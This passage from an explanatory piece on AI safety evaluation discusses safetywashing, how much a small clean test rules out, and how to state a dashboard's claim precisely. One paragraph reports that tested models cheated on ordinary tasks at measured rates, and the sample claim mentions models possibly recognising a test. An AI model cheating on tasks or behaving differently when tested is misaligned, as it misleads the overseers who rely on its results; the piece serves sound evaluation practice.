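A model's safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable, not because it has become safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined many models' results on standard ability tests into one capability score, then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Some correlated strongly, at roughly 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. On a test of hazardous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe because they know more dangerous information. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety.

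The improvement can be real even when the correlation is strong. A model that knows more may repeat fewer false medical claims, which benefits its users whatever the reason. But the score can't show that the developer's safety work caused the improvement, or that the model has become safer in ways that don't depend on knowledge. The correlations also come from models from 2024 or earlier, so they may not hold for newer models.

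A platform that holds scores for many models can run the same check on its own tests. If a new model's safety score rises by about as much as its gain in ability would predict, the team shouldn't attribute the rise to the model's new safety training.

### The case for a limited pass

Passing a small test is still useful evidence, because small tests are good at catching bad models. If a model leaks addresses in 2% of conversations, the 300-conversation test has a more than 99% chance of catching it, even with a detector that misses one leak in ten.

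Current models often differ enough for a clean result to be useful. Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. If runs were independent, a model with the higher rate would almost never complete 100 runs without cheating, while one with the lower rate would do so about 45% of the time. A clean result in 100 runs therefore rules out a rate of 18.6%, but not one of 3%.

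A cheap test can screen out the worst candidates early, so that red-teamers and experts can spend their time on the rest. Requiring every test to do more would be impractical, because ruling out a leak rate above 0.01% takes 30,000 conversations without a leak, and testing for each additional harm would take as many again. Monitoring after release is often the only practical way to find very rare failures, such as the cases Anthropic found in its staff's use of Mythos 5.1.

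The screening test can rule out frequent leaks but not rare ones. Its result becomes misleading when people quote it as the final verdict, for example when a team skips red-teaming because the dashboard shows "safe".

### Replacing the word "safe"

As with the fraud test's registry entry, the dashboard should print the claim that the result supports. For the address test, it might read:

> We tested the 20 November snapshot of the customer-service model with its production system prompt, order-lookup tool and default sampling settings. It did not reveal another customer's address in any of 300 independent English conversations, but leaks could still occur in up to about 1.4% of such conversations. When we instructed a copy of the model to leak, the detector caught 18 of 20 leaks. We did not test skilled attackers, other languages, conversations longer than ten messages or other tools, and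 we did not measure whether the model recognised the test.

The 1.4% figure uses the lower estimate of the detector's accuracy. If there is only room for a few words, "no leaks in 300 conversations; true rate could be 1.4%" is still much better than "safe". At 100,000 such conversations a month, 1.4% would mean up to 1,400 leaked addresses, and the person approving the release should see that number too.
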